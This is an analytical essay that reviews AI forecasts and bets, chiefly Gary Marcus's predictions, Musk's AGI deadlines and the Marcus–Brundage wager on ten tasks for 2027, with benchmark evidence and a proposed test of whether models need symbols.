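On Christmas Day 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus (2022) published what he called seven dark predictions about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected GPT-4 to eclipse ChatGPT completely and guaranteed that "minds will be blown", but he argued that it would keep the faults of GPT-3 because it had essentially the same architecture.

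| | Prediction | Outcome for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will make many stupid errors that are hard to predict | Correct |
| 2 | Its reasoning about physics, psychology and mathematics will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | Correct |
| 3 | Hallucinations will be common and easy to induce | Correct |
| 4 | Developers will not be able to connect its output reliably to other programs | Partly wrong |
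| 5 | It will not be an AGI, and without external aids it will not drive a car reliably or beat Meta's program Cicero at the game Diplomacy | Correct about AGI |
| 6 | Aligning it with what people want will remain an unsolved problem | Correct |
| 7 | AGI will come from more structured systems, with language models as only one part | Undecided |

More specifically, Marcus's second prediction was that GPT-4 would solve many of the individual questions in existing benchmarks but fail in longer and more complex situations. This was reasonably accurate, as GPT-4 impressed nearly everyone but could not do Olympiad geometry.

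Marcus's fourth prediction was his clearest miss. He wrote that nobody would be able to "simply and directly hook up" GPT-4 to a database or a virtual assistant and get predictable results. Within months OpenAI had connected it to a Python interpreter, and developers were building products in which the model's output controlled other software. Marcus could reply that the results were not fully predictable, and that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa did not improve much through 2024. But by 2025 he was citing the same interpreter as proof that he had been right about symbols, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that such connections would be too unreliable to use.

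In January 2025 Marcus judged that the predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He also reissued the essay for the next model as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, explaining that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout, trimmed a few lines and left almost everything else alone. He added that he "was right on the money then".

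The reuse partly supports him, because it shows that the same faults lasted for years. It also shows that some of the predictions were unlikely to fail. Any imperfect language model will make some stupid errors, and Marcus did not say how many would count as "a significant number". The first, third and sixth predictions could remain true even if a model improved enormously. He hoped that if all seven came true the field would "finally realize that it is time to move on", but the first six describe only one model and don't cover what its successors could do.

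### Hinton's radiologists and Musk's deadline

Some bold forecasts by deep learning advocates also failed. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2021, programs could match specialists at some single tasks, such as finding tumours on a mammogram, but no program could do the whole job, and hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists.

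Hinton's forecast about performance could have come true without justifying his advice about employment. A program could read most scans better than a doctor and still not replace one, because radiologists also choose which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and discuss the findings with other doctors. But the forecast about reading scans also failed. A network that does well on images from one hospital may do worse on images from another hospital's machines, which is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation.

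In April 2024, during a live audio discussion on X, Elon Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He based this on AI hardware, which he thought was growing at least tenfold every year, and on a stream of software advances.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AGI superior to humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus then offered Musk the larger bet in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. Musk is not known to have replied. He had also ignored a smaller bet Marcus offered in 2022, which had a later deadline.

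Musk didn't specify a test, but his forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. The AI systems of 2025 were better than most people at some mathematics and programming, but much worse at many simple tasks. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The claim would have been harder to dismiss for mathematics by late 2026, but Musk had not limited it to any subject.

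### Marcus's forecasts for 2025

Marcus began 2025 by publishing *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, in which he made 17 forecasts with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He opened the high-confidence list by contradicting Musk, writing, "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year." In the same list, he contradicted Hinton by forecasting that AI would replace few if any radiologists. He also expected that hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI, that profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent, that driverless cars would stay limited to a modest number of cities, and that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce.

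At the end of the year Marcus counted 16 of his 17 predictions as correct. The score is plausible, and his forecasts were much closer to what happened than Musk's. But the score is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the predictions were that something would continue as before, and most things do over a single year. The predictions about reliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors were also likely to succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one successful forecast than three. Most of the list also had no agreed test or outside judge, which can affect the score. When Alexander judged his own bet in 2022, he gave Imagen three passes, while independent raters gave it one.

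The most debatable prediction is the one about agents, which Marcus expected to be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Newport's account supports him on most kinds of office work, but not on programming, where Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already useful. Since programming is not a very narrow use, Marcus was right about the typical agent of 2025 but wrong about coding agents, the most important kind. He celebrated them as neurosymbolic the following April.

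Marcus's count also left out his less confident forecasts. One of them, made with medium confidence, was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies start to fall, but they rose steeply. Investors valued OpenAI at just over $150 billion in late 2024 and about $500 billion a year later. Marcus had made the same kind of mistake before. In his review of 2024, he admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" after doubting that OpenAI would manage another big funding round. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that people would see 2024 as a year of disillusionment with AI.

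One of his low-confidence forecasts did better. He thought there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, meaning one generally agreed to be a huge leap forward in every area. GPT-5 came out that August, but few people thought it was a leap of that size.

The table collects the forecasts from both sides.

| Forecast | Made by | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | 2021 | Wrong |
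| DALL-E 2's confusions will go away within months | Alexander, 2022 | None fixed | Wrong, it took two to three years |
| An image generator will pass three of five prompts | Alexander, against Vitor, June 2022 | 1 June 2025 | Correct, GPT-4o passed all five |
| A generator will do so in 2023 (90%) | Metaculus forecasters | End of 2023 | Wrong, the best passed two |
| GPT-4 will keep the faults of GPT-3 (six predictions) | Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4's release | Five largely correct, one partly wrong |
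| AI will be smarter than any one human | Musk, April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Wrong, and no bet was made |
| 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 | Marcus, January 2025 | End of 2025 | 16 correct by his own count |
| Valuations of AI companies could start to fall | Marcus, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong |

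## Bets that are still open

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage that runs to the end of 2027. Brundage, an independent AI policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently advising the company on its readiness for AGI. A panel of judges will decide the bet, unlike Marcus's forecasts for 2025, which he scored himself.

### Ten tasks, eight needed

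Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult |
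| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient people |
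| 8 | Write Oscar-level screenplays | Most proficient people |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Most proficient people |
| 10 | Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient people |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement". If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

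Let p be the probability that AI manages eight. Judged on money alone, Brundage breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p),

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Both men have also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result really determines who directs the whole $22,000. The break-even point stays the same. Without the bet Brundage could have directed $20,000 for certain, and with it he directs $22,000 with probability p.

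Marcus's acceptance of these odds shows only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91 per cent, as nearly any sceptic would. He and Brundage added a note to their post warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

In early January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. They were much more optimistic about AI doing some of the individual tasks given more time, putting the chance of it reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99 per cent, and of it formalising arbitrary proofs at 90 per cent.

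The requirement for prize-level work most likely explains the difference. For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two of the ten tasks, so it must produce at least one Pulitzer-level book, Oscar-level screenplay or Nobel-level discovery. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten read the terms the same way and thought everyone would agree that AI had not yet done this.

The judges, whom Marcus and Brundage must both accept, may consult anyone and take months to decide. They will assess whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, which the post suggests might be $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task that nobody has attempted because there is no money in it can still count for Brundage. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

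*2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus forecast at the start of 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. On 3 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. No panel had ruled by then. Under these rules, the judges will ask what AI could do within the cost limit, whether or not anyone has demonstrated it, so their ruling could differ from Marcus's tally.

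### Films, novels and obituaries

Google showed in February 2024, before the bet, that a language model could answer questions about a film. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the plot of a 44-minute silent comedy by Buster Keaton and picked out small details. But the film was a century old, and people had written a great deal about it. The bet calls for a film that the model has never seen or read reviews of, so judges would need a new release. They would also have to test whether the model laughs at the right moments, which Marcus had proposed as a test for GPT-10 in 2022.

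Some films are ambiguous even to people. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post asked what an AI should say about *No Country for Old Men*, which never shows whether the killer murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that "hard to say", with considerations on each side, would be a great answer. Another reader thought the film settles the matter, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves her house. Judges would have to agree on the correct answers before they could grade the AI's answers.

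Novels should be easier because they are already text. A novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, and the leading models can process that much at once. The judges still have to choose books published after the model's training and decide how many mistakes "reliably" allows.

The obituary task was placed among the skills of ordinary adults, but Marcus and Brundage later specified the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*, which few adults could match. If an obituary contained 60 checkable facts and the AI got each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of its obituaries would be free of errors (0.995^60). The word "obvious" in the terms gives judges some discretion, however, and the *Times* itself prints corrections. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus listed things that smart people can usually do and machines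 still struggle with, starting with not making things up.

### New video games

There is much better public evidence about video games. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions on each turn. It has to experiment to find out what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed when they first played.

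On games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private, the best score for a leading model was 0.51 per cent at the launch and 7.78 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the whole run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the two overall scores are safer to rely on.

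*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent with the second kind of harness. Tufa Labs won the open contest with a score of 72.56 per cent, using a system that can run offline.

Commercial games are a different test. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, records that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. A newer model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. Both games are over 20 years old and have many guides online. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, agents with a specially built harness won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty, but none of their 21 runs two levels higher. Those results are far below a top player's, but Marcus and Brundage ask only for the basics.

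AI can therefore learn unfamiliar games quickly and with little compute if they are small and turn-based. The judges would have to decide whether that is enough for "almost any new video game", which surely includes fast three-dimensional games. Even so, Marcus's tally of zero looks too strict here.

### Legal briefs and long programs

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Software built around a model can now prevent that mistake by looking up every citation in a database and rejecting any it cannot find. One reader of the bet expected something like this, which he called a "reality interrogation wrapper", to bring legal briefs and biographies within reach. But a database lookup cannot show that a real case supports the argument, so the bet's judges would still need lawyers to compare AI briefs with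 human ones, preferably without knowing which was which.

Another reader pointed out that any system might produce one clean brief by luck. The terms require reliability for novels and code but don't mention it for briefs. A sensible panel would ask for many briefs anyway.

Length is no longer the main obstacle to writing long programs, since Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann proof. The difficulty is the phrase "bug-free". If a programmer leaves r bugs in every thousand lines, scattered at random, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is

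e^(−10r).

At one bug per thousand lines, a 10,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having no bugs. For an even chance, the rate must fall to about one bug in 14,000 lines. Testing cannot show that no bugs are left. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but in this task the specification is in ordinary language, and the AI could misread it.

Almost no human programmer would meet the criterion if it were read literally, so the judges will probably accept programs that survive thorough testing. They must also choose which programs to ask for. One reader observed that an operating-system kernel is far harder to write than a website, and that 10,000 lines of the logic language Prolog can express hundreds of times as much as 10,000 lines of Cobol.

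Businesses still have people check the code that agents write. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. This is weak evidence about bugs, since companies review human code too, but it suggests that few would accept 10,000 lines of agent-written code without review.

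### Books, screenplays and discoveries

AI is furthest from success in books and screenplays. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' explanations of mathematics as poorly written, and such explanations demand less of style than a novel does. Readers of the bet suggested a blind test in which judges try to pick out an AI's book from unfamiliar prize-winning ones. Asking the judges to rank the books would be better, because a dull book can pass as human. Several readers also thought prize-level work was an odd requirement for *general* intelligence, since almost nobody can do it.

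If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, including a Nobel-level discovery. The best candidates for that discovery are in mathematics, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether it counts as science.

The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important enough for the bet. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also writes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics, which matters for whether the proof counts as a paradigm shift. His point about guidance is convincing, and it probably means the proof does not meet the bet's terms.

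By contrast, OpenAI's results of October 2026 involved very little human help, but the judges would have to find a Nobel-level discovery among them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. AI has thus met the two conditions separately and has a year left to meet them together.

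### Formalising published proofs

Marcus and Brundage's original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. The bettors softened this requirement after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Davis, who had devised the task. The judges would now choose 20 papers from different areas. The proofs in these papers may use only theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors have not yet set the page limit.

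The AI must succeed with all 20 papers. A system that formalises 90 per cent of such papers would have a 12 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.9^20). An even chance would require a success rate of nearly 97 per cent.

That may well be achievable. Voss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that Anthropic had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the Riemann proof. Andrew Wiles's original proof is long and difficult, so most papers the judges might choose would be easier. Litt has also become less sceptical. By August 2026 he had conceded his own bet that AI could not write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*).

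As with the Riemann proof, people would still have to confirm that each formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, because an AI could otherwise pass by proving something similar but easier. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard put this check first on a list of checks for any formal proof.

On this evidence, Brundage's chances look better than the 17 per cent that forecasters gave him in January 2025, before models could do most of this. His own implied 91 per cent still looks too high. Even if AI makes a discovery that the judges accept, he probably needs all seven of the tasks that don't involve prizes. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance, he would get all seven only 70 per cent of the time.

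### The offer to Musk

Four of the ten tasks come from an earlier offer. In late May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, give the terms, which Marcus had worked out with Davis. An AGI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

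- understanding films
- understanding novels
- working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- formalising arbitrary proofs

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within hours other experts had raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on its website. Musk did not reply, and Marcus later wrote that Musk "didn't have the guts to accept".

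Musk may have passed up a bet he would have won. None of the five tests requires prize-level work, and AI would only have to pass the ones on films, novels and proofs by 2029. Metaculus asked a closely matching question, whether more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, and by January 2025 forecasters put the chance at 96 per cent. Marcus could therefore win his bet with Brundage in 2027 even if AI were by then good enough for him to have lost to Musk. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking test because they did not want their bet to depend on advances in robots.

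Musk's latest forecast has the same deadline as the Brundage bet. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level". All ten tasks in the Brundage bet are digital, so Musk can be right only if AI can do all of them. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on this forecast too, and says he again got no answer.

### What a bet on abilities cannot settle

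The ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage don't specify how the AI has to work, so the result may not show whether a network needs operations over variables. If Brundage won with a system that constantly called Lean and a Python interpreter, Marcus could pay and still maintain that symbols had made the difference. Brundage could also lose because AI novels are dull, which wouldn't be evidence for either side.

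How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(result | symbols needed) / P(result | symbols not needed).

Suppose someone thinks symbols are equally likely to be necessary or unnecessary for AI. They give AI a 35 per cent chance of passing eight tasks if symbols are unnecessary. If symbols are necessary, they still give it 30 per cent, because companies have already connected their models to symbolic tools. A win for Brundage after three years would lower their belief that symbols are necessary only from 50 per cent to 46.

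ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used a shorthand to track what had changed. In one game it noted the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts. This is very close to the cognitive models that Marcus asked for in 2020, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But ARC Prize says Astra developed the shorthand itself, which is what LeCun and Browning would have expected of a network that learns to use symbols. The result therefore supports both Marcus's view that symbols are useful and his opponents' view that engineers don't have to build them in.

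Secrecy makes such results even harder to interpret. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) points out that OpenAI had not disclosed its system's architecture, its failure rate or how it used Lean. He writes that the October results could be a real step towards AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". He is right that we cannot tell which from the proofs alone.

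A better test keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the system around it. In July 2026 two groups did this with ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent in the ordinary setup and 95.35 per cent with Schema.

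Schema's result appears to favor explicit symbols, but its gain could also have come from other changes. Schema changed how the model handled memory and planning, and it replayed any game scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. In the same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain for the same model without adding a symbolic program. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations so that they still fit in its context window. Some of the model's difficulty had evidently come from losing earlier information.

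A wager that could test the need for symbols would have to separate them:

1. The bettors choose a model and freeze its weights. They run it in two versions with the same memory, the same number of tokens and the same number of attempts.
2. One version can only write notes to itself in ordinary text. The other can also write programs and run them in an interpreter.
3. After the freeze, somebody independent generates 500 new problems that need many exact steps, such as Marcus's frog puzzle with hundreds of arrivals and departures.
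4. The bettors name the passing score beforehand. Someone who believes that pure LLMs cannot reliably apply algorithms would bet that the text-only version scores below 99 per cent.

With 500 problems, a model whose true accuracy is 95 per cent would have less than one chance in 100,000 of scoring 99 per cent, so luck would hardly matter. If the text-only version passed, the interpreter would be convenient but not necessary for problems of this kind. If only the version with the interpreter passed, that model would need its symbolic tool. Its successor might not, so the bettors should agree to repeat the test on later models up to a fixed date.

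Passing without tools would not show whether the network had learned to manipulate symbols or found another method. To find out, the bettors would have to look inside the network, as Marcus proposed in 2020 and McCoy and colleagues have since begun to do. Researchers could find where the network stores the number of frogs, change that number and predict the new answer. If the predictions were correct for nearly every problem, the network would be binding values to variables in a sense that Marcus should accept, even though nobody had built in that ability.

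The bettors would also need to see how the company trained the model. If a symbolic program had generated millions of worked examples for it, Marcus could say that symbols were necessary, and his opponent could say that the network had simply learned from data. They would have to agree in advance how to count such a model, which might be the hardest term to negotiate after eight years of arguing over what "hybrid" means.
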